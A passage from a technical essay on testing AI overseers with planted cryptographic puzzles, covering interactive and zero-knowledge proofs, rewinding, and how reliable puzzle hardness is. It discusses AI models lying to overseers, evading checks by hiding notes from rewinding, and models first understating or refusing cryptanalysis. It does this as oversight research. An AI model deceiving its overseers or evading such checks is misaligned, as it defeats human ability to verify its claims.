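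In a real test, the AI holds the secret, so its messages may differ from M's. Suppose the overseer, given the puzzle, can tell the AI's messages from M's with an advantage of at most δ. Replacing the AI with M then changes a₁ and a₀ by at most δ each, so the gap is at most ε + 2δ. If a designer measures a gap of 30 percentage points and ε is one point, δ must be at least 14.5 points. The AI must therefore have behaved differently depending on what it knew. Perhaps it hedged more when it was lying, or wrote longer arguments.

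Such a gap is a finding about that AI, but only weak evidence for the oversight method. An AI that writes what it would have written without the secret reveals nothing about it, and training against the overseer pushes the AI toward doing this. A designer can find the source of a gap by rerunning the test with an AI that never receives the secret. If the gap remains, the puzzles themselves reveal the answer, and if it disappears, the overseer was inferring the answer from what the AI wrote.

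An overseer that looks for signs that the AI is lying is acting as a deception detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, which they need to evaluate such detectors. Planted puzzles partly meet this need, because the designer knows that the AI's statement was false and can check that the AI knew it too. But an AI that lies because the designer told it to may show different signs from one that lies for its own reasons.

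### Claims that come with a certificate

The ceiling disappears when an honest AI can send something that M could not write. If the AI says that a network contains a 60-point clique, the overseer can ask for the 60 points as a certificate and check the 1,770 links between them. For a pseudorandom string, the certificate is the seed, and for a square modulo N, it is one square root. A false claim has no certificate, except in the rare null instance that contains the structure by accident.

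An overseer that requires a certificate and checks it can accept every true claim from a cooperative AI and almost no false ones. A test with planted problems shows whether the overseer asks for proof, checks it, and still insists on it when the AI offers an excuse instead. The test is easy to pass, but an overseer that accepts claims because they are well written will fail.

How much the overseer learns when an AI refuses to show the certificate depends on how often honest AIs refuse. Suppose that true and false claims are equally common, that a liar always refuses because it has no certificate, and that an honest AI refuses with probability h. After a refusal, the probability that the claim is true is h/(1 + h). If honest AIs refuse 5% of the time, this is just under 5%, and the overseer should reject the claim. If the rules forbid the AI to show the certificate, h is 1 and the probability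 stays at one-half.

An AI may have good reason to refuse to give a certificate, which may be confidential or reveal more than the claim. For example, the number 4 has four square roots modulo 77: 2, 9, 68 and 75. An overseer that squares 2 and asks the AI for a root of 4 may get the answer 9. The difference, 7, is one of the two secret primes whose product is 77. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this trick works at least half the time when the AI picks its root at random, so an AI should not give out roots of numbers that the overseer has chosen. A root of a number chosen by the designer is safe, because the overseer could have produced such a pair itself by picking a root and squaring it. Even then, the AI must give the same root each time, or an overseer that resets the conversation and asks again can soon find the primes.

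### Claims the AI cannot certify

When the AI says that a network contains no hidden clique, the overseer cannot ask it for comparable evidence. One missing link disproves one proposed clique, but there are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to choose 60 points from 10,000.

If a program searches for a clique and finds none, the record of its run is a proof that none exists. Researchers in proof complexity study how long such proofs must be. *Clique Is Hard on Average for Sherali-Adams with Bounded Coefficients* (2024) proves a minimum length for proofs in one system, which uses linear inequalities and restricts the size of the numbers in them. In a random network of n points whose largest clique has D points, where D is at most 2 log₂ n, a proof that there is no much larger clique needs n^Ω(D) steps, or at least n raised to some constant multiple of D. When D is close to that maximum, this grows in much the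 same way as the guessing attack on a planted clique, so proofs of this kind offer no dramatic shortcut. The theorem does not give the constant, so it can't be used to calculate the minimum length for a particular network.

de Rezende, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity*, proved exponential lower bounds for two other proof systems. One of them, cutting planes, underlies many programs for integer optimization. Their networks have far more links than the coin-flip networks of a planted-clique test, so the result is supporting evidence and not a direct guarantee.

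Another known bound applies to every proof system, though only for some networks, and it assumes that certain unsatisfiable logical formulas have no short proofs of unsatisfiability. This assumption, the Nondeterministic Exponential Time Hypothesis, is a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, recent AI-discovered results that would refute the ordinary hypothesis are still under review. If they are right, they also refute the stronger one, because a record of a fast search would itself be a short proof. The bounds for particular proof systems depend on neither hypothesis.

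For a test, though, a variant of the ceiling argument matters more than the length of proofs. A null network contains no secret, so the designer can tell the honest AI only that it is null. If the honest AI could use this to convince the overseer, a liar facing a planted network could pretend to have been told the same thing and follow the same procedure. The overseer could not accept the honest AI noticeably more often than this liar, provided the budget also covers the AI's computation. Otherwise, a judge could run the procedure and the overseer together to tell null networks from planted ones, which indistinguishability rules out.

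Even if short proofs exist, the honest AI has no feasible way to find them without a secret or far more computing power than the budget allows. Questioning does not change this. Shamir proved in the early 1990s that an overseer can verify any claim of this type by questioning a sufficiently powerful prover, but the standard method requires the prover to add up a quantity over every candidate, and no AI can do that for 10¹⁵⁸ sets of points.

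### Proving that a number is not a square

Questioning the AI helps when the same secret reveals whether the answer is yes or no. In the puzzle about squares modulo N, anyone who knows the two primes can identify non-squares as easily as squares. Goldwasser and colleagues used this to design an interactive proof, an exchange that can convince a weak checker of true claims but almost never of false ones.

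Suppose the AI claims that x is not a square modulo N. As before, x has Jacobi symbol +1, so the overseer can't tell on its own whether the claim is true. Each round has three steps.

1. The overseer picks a random number z that shares no factor with N and secretly flips a coin. On heads, it sends the AI z² modulo N. On tails, it sends z² × x modulo N.
2. The AI uses the primes to work out whether the number it received is a square, and replies "heads" if it is and "tails" if it isn't.
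3. The overseer compares the reply with its coin and rejects the claim if they differ.

If the claim is true, a square times x is never a square, so the AI can always tell how the coin landed. With N = 77 and x = 6, an overseer that picks z = 3 sends 9 on heads and 54 on tails. 9 is a square, but 54 is not, because no square leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7.

If the claim is false, x is a square and so is every number the overseer sends. For example, if x = 4, the overseer may send 36 because it picked z = 6 and got heads, or because it picked z = 3 and got tails. Every square is equally likely on heads and on tails, so the number gives no information about the coin. The liar can only guess, with probability 1/2 of being right. It guesses correctly in all 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

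This bound does not depend on factoring being hard. The liar already has the primes, and even unlimited computing power would not reveal the coin to it. The overseer needs a coin that the AI can neither see nor predict. If the overseer is a language model, a separate program should pick z and flip the coin, because a language model's attempts at random choices may follow a pattern, and anything in its visible text could reveal the result.

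An honest AI may also make arithmetic mistakes. If it answers each challenge correctly 95% of the time, it gets through 20 rounds without an error only 36% of the time. An overseer that requires at least 18 correct answers out of 20 would accept this AI about 92% of the time and a liar only about once in 5,000 attempts.

Researchers describe these two kinds of error with the terms completeness and soundness. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study such exchanges between neural networks in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. They write ε_c for the probability of rejecting a true claim from an honest prover and ε_s for the probability of accepting a false claim from any prover, and they call a proof system valid if the two add up to less than 1. The gap between the acceptance rates is at least 1 − ε_c − ε_s, so a valid system has a gap above zero. With the 18-out-of-20 rule and the error-prone AI, the gap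 is about 92 percentage points.

### Proving a claim without giving away the secret

The AI could have given the overseer the primes, which would have been a quicker proof that x is not a square. But then the overseer could solve every other puzzle with the same N, and the designer would have to make a new N for each round. The AI would also have lost the advantage that made it worth overseeing.

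The exchange of challenges seems to avoid this, since each reply only gives the result of a coin flip that the overseer has already seen. But an overseer may not follow the rules. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the overseer sends the number 42 as a challenge instead of making a number from z. It learns from the reply whether 42 is a square, which it could not have worked out itself. In a test that reuses N, it could send the number from the next round and get the answer in advance.

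Their remedy makes the overseer show that it built the challenge properly, without revealing which way the coin fell. Along with the challenge, the overseer sends many pairs of numbers, each containing a random square and x times a random square, in random order. For each pair, the AI chooses at random between two demands. The overseer must either show how it made both numbers or give a square root of the product of the challenge and one of them. Only an overseer that knows how the challenge was made could meet both demands for a pair. An overseer that took the challenge from elsewhere fails about half the demands, and the AI then stops answering.

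The result is a zero-knowledge proof, from which the overseer learns only that the claim is true. Formally, a proof qualifies if the overseer could have produced a realistic record of the exchange by itself, because then it cannot have learned anything else from the exchange.

Claims that a number is a square have a simpler proof of this kind. Suppose the AI has to prove that 4 is a square modulo 77 without revealing the root 2. It picks another number, say 3, and sends its square, 9. The overseer flips a coin. On heads, the AI must show a root of 9, so it sends 3. On tails, it must show a root of 9 × 4 = 36, so it sends 3 × 2 = 6. If 4 were not a square, 9 and 36 could not both be squares, so the AI could meet at most one of the two demands and would fail each round with probability at least 1/2.

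The overseer learns nothing about the root because it could fake the whole record by choosing the result of the coin flip first. For tails, it would pick 6, square it to get 36, and divide by 4 to get the opening number, 9.

That protection fails if the overseer can return the AI to an earlier state. The overseer could save the AI's state after the AI sends the 9, ask for the answer to heads, restore the saved state and ask for the answer to tails. It would then have both 3 and 6, and could divide 6 by 3 to get the secret root. Whoever runs the AI model can do this easily. A designer who wants the secret to stay secret must prevent the overseer from restoring saved states, or use a proof that keeps the secret even when the overseer restores them.

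Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, proved that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. An AI can thus prove that a network contains a 60-point clique without revealing any of its members. This weakens confidentiality as an excuse for withholding a certificate. If the designer gives the AI the software it needs to run the proof, an overseer can treat a refusal to use it much like a refusal to show the certificate.

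### Tasks that depend on outside judgement

Squares and cliques have exact definitions, so an overseer can check a certificate by calculation alone. Much of the work people want AI systems to do also depends on something outside the calculation, such as a person's judgement or a laboratory measurement. Theorists call such a source an oracle, which anyone can question but nobody can see how it reaches its answers. The general theorems about interactive proofs, including Shamir's, do not apply to calculations that use an arbitrary oracle.

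Debate between two AI systems is one way around this, but it assumes that one of them argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for ways a single AI could prove its answer without anyone having to trust it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that no efficient method works for every calculation, because a result may depend on all the oracle's answers, and the overseer would then have to check each one. Chen and colleagues found methods for two special cases. In one, the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which is regular enough that the overseer needs to ask the oracle only one question. In the other, the calculation is robust, so its result stays the same if a small share of the answers is wrong.

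Spot checks work when a small fraction of wrong answers can't change the result. Suppose the result stays correct with errors in up to 5% of the answers. To support a false result, the AI must then misreport more than 5% of them. An overseer that checks 90 answers at random would have less than a 1% chance of missing every error, whether the calculation used a thousand answers or a billion. The difficult part, and most of the work by Chen and colleagues, is stopping the AI from changing its answers after it learns which ones the overseer will check.

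*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* solves that problem by letting the overseer rewind the AI, the same power that broke the zero-knowledge proof. The overseer saves the AI's state after the AI has computed its full list of answers, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The AI never learns which entries the overseer has already seen, so it can't adapt its answers. In an experiment with a small image classifier as the oracle, the overseer typically needed about 76 questions, while the largest calculation used 67 million. The method took an eighth of the time needed to run that calculation directly, but running the calculation was faster when it used fewer than about seven million questions. The guarantee fails if a dishonest AI can store notes somewhere that the overseer does not restore.

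A search for a hidden back door in a program is not a robust calculation, because the verdict can depend on the answer about a single line. If one line out of a million makes the program unsafe, 90 random checks will almost certainly miss it. The same is true of a planted flaw deliberately confined to one place.

### Zero-knowledge oversight

An overseer may also have to check work based on confidential data. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of a company that used an AI to design a drug molecule. A possible partner wants proof that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but the company wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. They prove that no zero-knowledge method can handle every claim of this sort, even if the overseer can spend much longer checking than the original calculation took.

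The proof uses a large table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. Each entry is a random pass or fail, and the AI claims that some molecule passes every test. The number of rows is set so that about 37% of tables contain no such molecule. When the table has none, a dishonest AI can pick any row and behave exactly as an honest AI would if that molecule had passed every test. The overseer can catch this only by looking up an entry in that row, which requires knowing the molecule. A reliable overseer must therefore also learn the molecule when the AI is honest.

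The theorem assumes that the oracle's answers are random, which real laboratory results are not. It shows that no single method can work for all oracles, but it does not rule out methods that exploit some regularity in a particular one. The theorem holds even if the overseer only has to catch liars with limited computing power, and even if the privacy requirement is only that the overseer not learn the whole secret. It also holds if a second AI argues the other side, as long as that AI is also limited to feasible computation.

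Chiesa and colleagues then show that digital signatures remove the obstacle. If the laboratory signs each result together with the question it answers, the AI can prove in zero knowledge that it holds a complete record of the tests in which every signature is valid and every result is a pass. The overseer never has to contact the laboratory. This works for every calculation that consults an oracle, and the overseer's check is short. The method requires a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. It also requires trust in the laboratory, which sees the molecule and must sign only genuine results.

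The impossibility theorem does not affect the planted puzzles, because checking a clique or a root involves no oracle. A designer could still borrow the idea of signatures and give the AI a signed note for each null network, which would let an honest AI prove that the network is null. But the overseer would then only have to check a signature, so the test would no longer reproduce the difficulty of showing that something is absent.

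### Which claims to put in a test

If an honest AI cannot show that it is honest, and a lying AI does nothing to reveal that it is lying, every overseer has a gap of at most ε, however careful or gullible. A careful overseer may accept 5% of claims and a gullible one 95%, but this difference reflects how trusting they are rather than how well they judge. Such rounds cannot show that one oversight method catches more lies than another, but they can show whether an overseer knows when to abstain and help check that the puzzles do not leak.

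A test meant to compare methods therefore needs claims that an honest AI can support. In most of the puzzle families, the AI can do this in only one direction.

| Family | How an honest AI can show that an instance is planted | How an honest AI can show that it is null |
|---|---|---|
| Squares modulo N | A root, or an interactive proof | The primes, or an interactive proof |
| Pseudorandom strings | The seed | No feasible way |
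| Noisy linear equations | The solution | Sets of equations that cancel, if the designer has planted them |
| Planted cliques and tensors | The clique or the subspace | No feasible way |
| Planted formulas | The hidden assignment | No feasible way |
| Formulas from multiplication | The two factors | The real factors, whose lengths do not fit |

If the designer plants 30 separate sets of 20 noisy equations that cancel, and the error rate is 1%, about 25 of the 30 sums will be even in a planted instance and about 15 in a null one. The overseer has to know that there are 30 sets and ask for all of them. Otherwise, an AI could pass off a planted instance as null by showing only the sets with odd sums.

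Claims that a number is not a square seem the best choice for a demanding test. The designer can forbid the AI to reveal the primes, and an honest AI can still prove its claim by answering the overseer's challenges. An overseer that asks the right questions can catch nearly every lie, but one that relies on the AI's prose will do no better than chance unless the AI accidentally reveals that it is lying. The designer can also vary how much help the overseer gets, from a full description of the protocol to none at all, to learn whether the overseer can work out what to ask on its own.

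## How far the hardness of the puzzles can be trusted

The ceiling on an overseer's gap, a₁ − a₀ ≤ ε, is only as reliable as the designer's estimate of ε, and nobody can measure ε directly. Even if every published attack on a puzzle fails, the overseer may find a better one. When cryptographers call a puzzle "provably hard", they can mean three different things, only one of which guarantees that the overseer cannot find the answer.

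### What "provably hard" can mean

A proof that a puzzle is hard is usually a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve the puzzle could also solve some better-studied problem. For example, finding square roots modulo N is about as hard as factoring N, because the trick that extracts the primes from an AI that supplies roots also works with any other method of finding roots. But the overseer only has to say whether a root exists, and nobody has found a reduction from factoring to that question, so it could turn out to be easy even if factoring is hard.

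Even a good reduction leaves doubt about whether the underlying problem is hard. Hurst (2026) writes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that for many public-key schemes, we can prove that an efficient attack would solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. A reduction can also give a much weaker guarantee than the underlying problem's hardness would suggest. Suppose the best method for the underlying problem takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the reduction has to run the overseer 2⁴⁰ times. The proof then guarantees only that the overseer needs about 2⁶⁰ steps.

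Other proofs need no unproved assumption but cover only some methods of attack. Three classes of method come up most often with planted problems:

- Statistical-query methods work only from averages over many random clauses or samples. Feldman and colleagues' bound for planted formulas concerns these.
- Low-degree methods compute a polynomial in the entries of the puzzle and compare it with a cut-off. In a planted-clique network, the number of links is a polynomial of degree 1 and the number of triangles has degree 3.
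- Sum-of-squares methods try to prove that no hidden structure exists. They assume that there is one and look for a contradiction, in the form of a sum of squares that would have to be negative.

These classes include many of the algorithms that people use on random problems, so a bound against all three is real evidence that a problem is hard. But Gaussian elimination belongs to none of them, and it solves error-free linear equations that are hard for algorithms in all three classes. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna, 2022) gives another exception. Low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds had suggested that no efficient algorithm could find a certain vector of plus and minus ones planted in a random subspace. A 1982 algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points) finds it quickly, but fails if the data contain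 more than tiny errors. An AI overseer can also try methods outside the three classes.

Withholding information is the only way to make a puzzle hard without relying on an assumption. Suppose the designer keeps a table of a million cells on a server, with one marked cell in a planted instance and none in a null one, and lets the overseer look at 1,000 cells. The overseer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mark, so its advantage in telling the two kinds of instance apart is at most 0.1 percentage points, however much computing power it has. An AI that knows where the mark is can still prove that it exists by naming the cell, which the overseer can check with a single look.

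Experiments that hide a passage of text from the judge also rely on withheld information. But an overseer that isn't allowed to see the evidence is in a different position from one that can see a million lines of code but can't understand them. To reproduce the second position, the designer has to show the overseer the whole puzzle. If the puzzle has a certificate, an overseer with unlimited time could then find it by trying every possibility, so the test has to rely on the overseer's limited computing power.

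Every puzzle that relies on limited computing power could turn out to be easy, because P versus NP is still unresolved. This is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer is yes, and the method is fast in practice, an overseer could find the certificate for any planted instance. The theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), wrote on 24 November that settling the question "remains far out of reach for man or machine". A proof that P and NP differ would not remove the doubt, because it would concern the worst instances and a test needs hard random ones. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, adds that even a proof that P equals NP would matter for cryptography only if the resulting method were efficient enough. The same distinction, between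 a theorem about how difficulty grows with problem size and an attack that works at a particular size, applies to most of what AI systems found in 2026.

### The ciphers that AI weakened in July

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks found mostly by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. This reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack still takes exponential time, and HAWK's larger keys remain impractical to break.

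The second attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer. The model made the best attack on the 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still impractical because it needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ inputs chosen by the attacker. A designer who makes pseudorandom strings with AES, using the seed as the key, uses all 10 rounds and publishes only two encrypted blocks per puzzle.

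Neither result affects the puzzle families at sizes a designer would use. A less prominent result in the same report is more worrying for anyone who adjusts difficulty by weakening a cipher. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of inputs and 2⁸⁶ units of work. The model's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ inputs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. A designer who had chosen 13 rounds based on the published figures would have mistaken a solvable puzzle for an impossible one.

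CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, shows how common this is. Most of the tasks come from four public competitions to choose new standards. According to the abstract, as reproduced in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five leading models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks. Recall of published work could partly explain those results. But each model also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack, and between 24 and 61 scaled-down variants. The lack of a known attack is therefore weak evidence that a little-studied scheme is hard to break, and even weaker evidence for a scaled-down version of one.

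### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It holds that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this is false. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm handles clauses of any fixed length and takes

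2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, multiplied by a fixed power of the formula's size. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n and eventually drops below cn for any c. Anthropic independently reached a similar result. According to Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

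The new algorithm would be faster only on extremely large formulas. The O in its running-time bound hides a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the algorithm needs more than 65,536 variables before it beats trying all 2ⁿ assignments. Older algorithms already solve any 3-SAT formula in about 1.31ⁿ steps, and on the same assumptions the new one would overtake them only beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ variables. A smaller constant would lower these figures, but practical solvers are even faster than the older algorithms on many formulas. They use conflict-driven clause learning, which records the cause of each dead end so that the search can avoid it later. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these solvers.

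The result most directly concerns planted formulas and Goldreich's generator. If each output bit of the generator depends on five seed bits, the puzzle is a formula over the seed bits with clauses of length five, so the new algorithm applies. A designer can no longer assume that each extra seed bit will always multiply the work by a fixed factor, though this probably makes no difference at a few thousand bits. For a generator built on AES, the formula also needs thousands of variables for the intermediate steps, so trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds is faster than using the new algorithm.

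The hypothesis had also supported other claims of hardness. For example, it implied that guessing and checking is essentially the best way to find a clique of k points in the worst case. Its failure removes that argument, but the claim may still be true. The argument never covered planted cliques in random networks, so the evidence that those are hard to find is largely unchanged.

### Two more conjectures fall, and a lower bound arrives

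Two other well-known conjectures were refuted in the same few weeks. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. Most theorists believed that this took about n² steps, but Anthropic obtained an algorithm that takes n^1.9992. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Most theorists believed that this took about n³ steps, but an algorithm from Anthropic takes n^2.9995 when the lengths are whole numbers.

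With a billion numbers, the 3SUM algorithm would save less than 2% of the work, even if each step took no longer than before. Neither problem could be used as a puzzle for an overseer, because computers solve both easily at ordinary sizes. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier in which his main reason for believing the conjectures was that many people had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. Much of the case for the hardness of planted cliques and factoring rests on the same kind of evidence.

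Gasarch proposes weaker replacements, such as the conjecture that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, but expects that AI may refute those too. He notes that the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain problems are hard even to solve approximately, did turn out to be true. But it concerns worst-case instances, and a proof of it doesn't give a designer a particular puzzle to use.

In November, Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n table of numbers is hard to compute. The permanent is the sum of the products from every possible way of choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column. The proof shows that any calculation that only adds and multiplies needs at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. This settles VP versus VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that had been open since the 1970s.

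The bound is of limited use for a test because it covers only a restricted class of methods. As Fortnow points out, circuits built from logical operations may be much more powerful than ones that only add and multiply. The bound is also small at practical sizes. If the hidden constant is 1, the minimum for a 1,000 × 1,000 table is about three million operations, or three per entry. None of the puzzle families depends on the permanent, so the theorem gives no further assurance that any of them is hard.

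### Lattices with and without structure

The result of 30 November came closest to a family of puzzles that designers use. In the noisy linear equations of LWE, the designer can draw every coefficient at random. To save space, cryptographers often draw only a few rows of coefficients and produce the others by shifting the entries and changing some signs. These versions involve structured lattices and underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that are meant to resist quantum computers.

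Researchers had long worried about the extra structure. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted the designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM, as saying that the best known attacks on its underlying problem did not use that structure. Five months later, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that uses it. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, which is quasipolynomial.

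The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far less computation and are already impractical, so the remark about the best known attacks remains true at the sizes in use.

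The quantum attack's advantage appears as each block grows. The standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks for extra security. A designer who instead enlarged a single block to make a structured puzzle harder would gain less than expected against a quantum attacker. The panel also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and take slightly less than exponential time.

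In November, Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or otherwise, on unstructured equations, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. The panel took this as meaningful evidence of their security. For a designer, this is the year's most reassuring finding, because a capable AI looked for weaknesses in these equations and Anthropic reported the results.

### What nobody outside the laboratories knows

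In other cases the findings are secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding the methods. They say that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected, but they do not name the systems that are. Whether these include RSA, a common encryption scheme, matters for puzzles that use squares modulo N, because both depend on the difficulty of factoring.

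Outsiders have tried to infer the answer from a 2 December advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA tells operators of sensitive systems to look for most elliptic curves, which underlie another common type of encryption, but it does not list RSA and still permits it as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that the widely used 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

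Hurst is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified the same approved algorithms, and the agency might have repeated it with or without a new attack. That is a good reason not to infer much from the missing curves. It is a weaker objection to the inference about RSA, since the agency would be unlikely to renew its approval of an algorithm it had just learned was broken. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, also cites the Financial Times as saying that the discovery does not affect RSA.

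Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, takes the other side and says he was briefed. In a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he tells readers to assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. He may only be advising them to replace everything that a quantum computer would eventually break, but he could also mean more than that.

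Factoring is probably still hard, so squares modulo N remain usable. The designer should follow the NSA's minimum of 3,072 bits for N, which means primes of about 460 digits instead of 300. SMBlog notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, but the primes in a test need to stay secret only until the overseer has given its last verdict on that N. However, a designer outside the leading laboratories can't rule out that an overseer built on one of their unreleased models can use an attack nobody else has heard of.

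### The secret in the quantum test

Researchers have previously misjudged how hard a planted secret was to find, in a test of quantum computers. In *Temporally Unstructured Quantum Computation* (2009), Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner proposed a way to check that a remote device was really quantum. The tester hides a secret string of bits in the design of a simple quantum circuit and asks the device to run the circuit many times, returning a string of bits each time. A returned string is a match if the number of positions where both it and the secret have a 1 is even. A quantum computer produces a match about 85% of the time, while the best strategy they knew for an ordinary computer produced one 75% of the time. The tester knows the secret, so they only need to count the matches.

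The evidence for the test's security was that ordinary computers struggle to simulate such circuits. But a cheat doesn't have to simulate the circuit if it can find the secret. Shepherd and Bremner posted an example online with a $25 prize for breaking it, and nobody did for about a decade.

In 2019 Gregory Kahanamoku-Meyer broke Shepherd and Bremner's puzzle in *Forging quantum data*. The 75% strategy made two random choices for every string it produced. He noticed that if he kept the first choice fixed and varied only the second, there was a 50% chance that every string would match. Each match gives a linear equation in the bits of the secret, so an attacker with enough matches can find the secret by Gaussian elimination. If the first choice was a bad one, the attacker makes another. The method worked on circuits with hundreds of quantum bits, and he published the secret from the $25 challenge.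 The weakness came from the regularity of the error-correcting code that Shepherd and Bremner had used to plant the secret. That regularity also made a quantum computer's output match so often.

In August 2023 Bremner, Cheng and Ji proposed a broader family of circuits designed to resist this attack, and argued that better parameters would also protect the original scheme. By December, Gross and Hangleiter had found attacks on both that worked over a wide range of parameters. The repair lasted four months, compared with ten years for the original, most likely because people were by then looking for attacks. A designer should therefore ask how hard anyone has tried to break a puzzle, as well as how long it has survived. Factoring has been studied for about 350 years, according to SMBlog, while the planted tensor problem appeared only in 2026.

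### Choosing the parameters

The computing budget behind ε has to cover everything the overseer can use, including solvers, rented computers and AI assistants that can look for new attacks. A budget of 10²⁵ operations, or about 2⁸³, is far too small to try every 128-bit seed. But the attack on HAWK roughly halved the effective length of its keys, and a similar discovery would reduce the work for a 128-bit seed to 2⁶⁴ operations, well within the budget. A 256-bit seed would still require 2¹²⁸. With the longer seed, the designer needs to publish 512 bits instead of 256 to keep accidental matches rare, which is a trivial increase. With planted cliques, however, the size of the table limits how much margin a designer can add.

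Before relying on a puzzle, the designer should have a strong AI try to break it, and should not take the AI's first answer as final. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, it replied that there was "nothing easy to find". It found the new attack only after they had repeatedly told it to look for original ideas. A model may also refuse to attack a puzzle it could have solved, because Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. To check for these problems, the designer can include some smaller puzzles that they know how to break. If the AI fails on those, its failure on the full-sized puzzles is little evidence that those are hard.

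Test designers should prefer puzzles with as little structure as possible. The attacks on HAWK, on structured lattices and on the quantum test all exploited some regularity that the designers had included for efficiency or convenience. Most test designers don't need that efficiency. FrodoKEM, for example, is an encryption scheme that uses unstructured equations. Its smallest version has 640 unknowns and uses whole numbers modulo 32,768, with errors of at most 12. A puzzle with those settings and 1,280 equations takes about 1.5 megabytes. A structured version could fit into a few kilobytes, but that saving hardly matters for a test with a few hundred rounds, though it does for a web browser making thousands of connections.

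CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and a designer can do the same with puzzles. For instance, the AI might claim that exactly one of two puzzles is planted, where one asks about a square modulo N and the other about noisy equations. An attacker could use an overseer that judges such claims better than chance to break either puzzle alone. To solve the first, the attacker would make the second itself, so that it knows the second answer, and then work out the first from the overseer's verdict. Judging the combined claim is therefore at least as hard as solving the harder of the two puzzles. However, an honest AI has to support its answer on both, so this works only with families of puzzles where it can show either that an instance is planted or that it is null. Noisy equations qualify only if the designer also plants sets of equations that cancel.

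Finally, the designer should keep some old instances with their answers secret and test each new generation of models on them without the secret. The designer needs about 800 instances of each kind to detect, with reasonable confidence, a leak that gives a model an advantage of five percentage points, and about 20,000 to detect an advantage of one point. If a new model does better than chance, the designer should retire that family of puzzles or make them larger. Earlier results may still hold, since an overseer without access to the new attack was still working without the answer. But scores from before and after the break are no longer comparable, and any overseer that might already have had the attack needs a new test.

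## Giving the AI the secret, and looking for it inside the model

How well an overseer catches bluffs may not predict how well it catches lies, so a test for catching lies needs an AI that knows the answer. The designer has to give the AI the secret, confirm that the AI can use it, and then get the AI to contradict it. How the designer does each step limits what the result can show.

### In the prompt, in the weights or behind a tool

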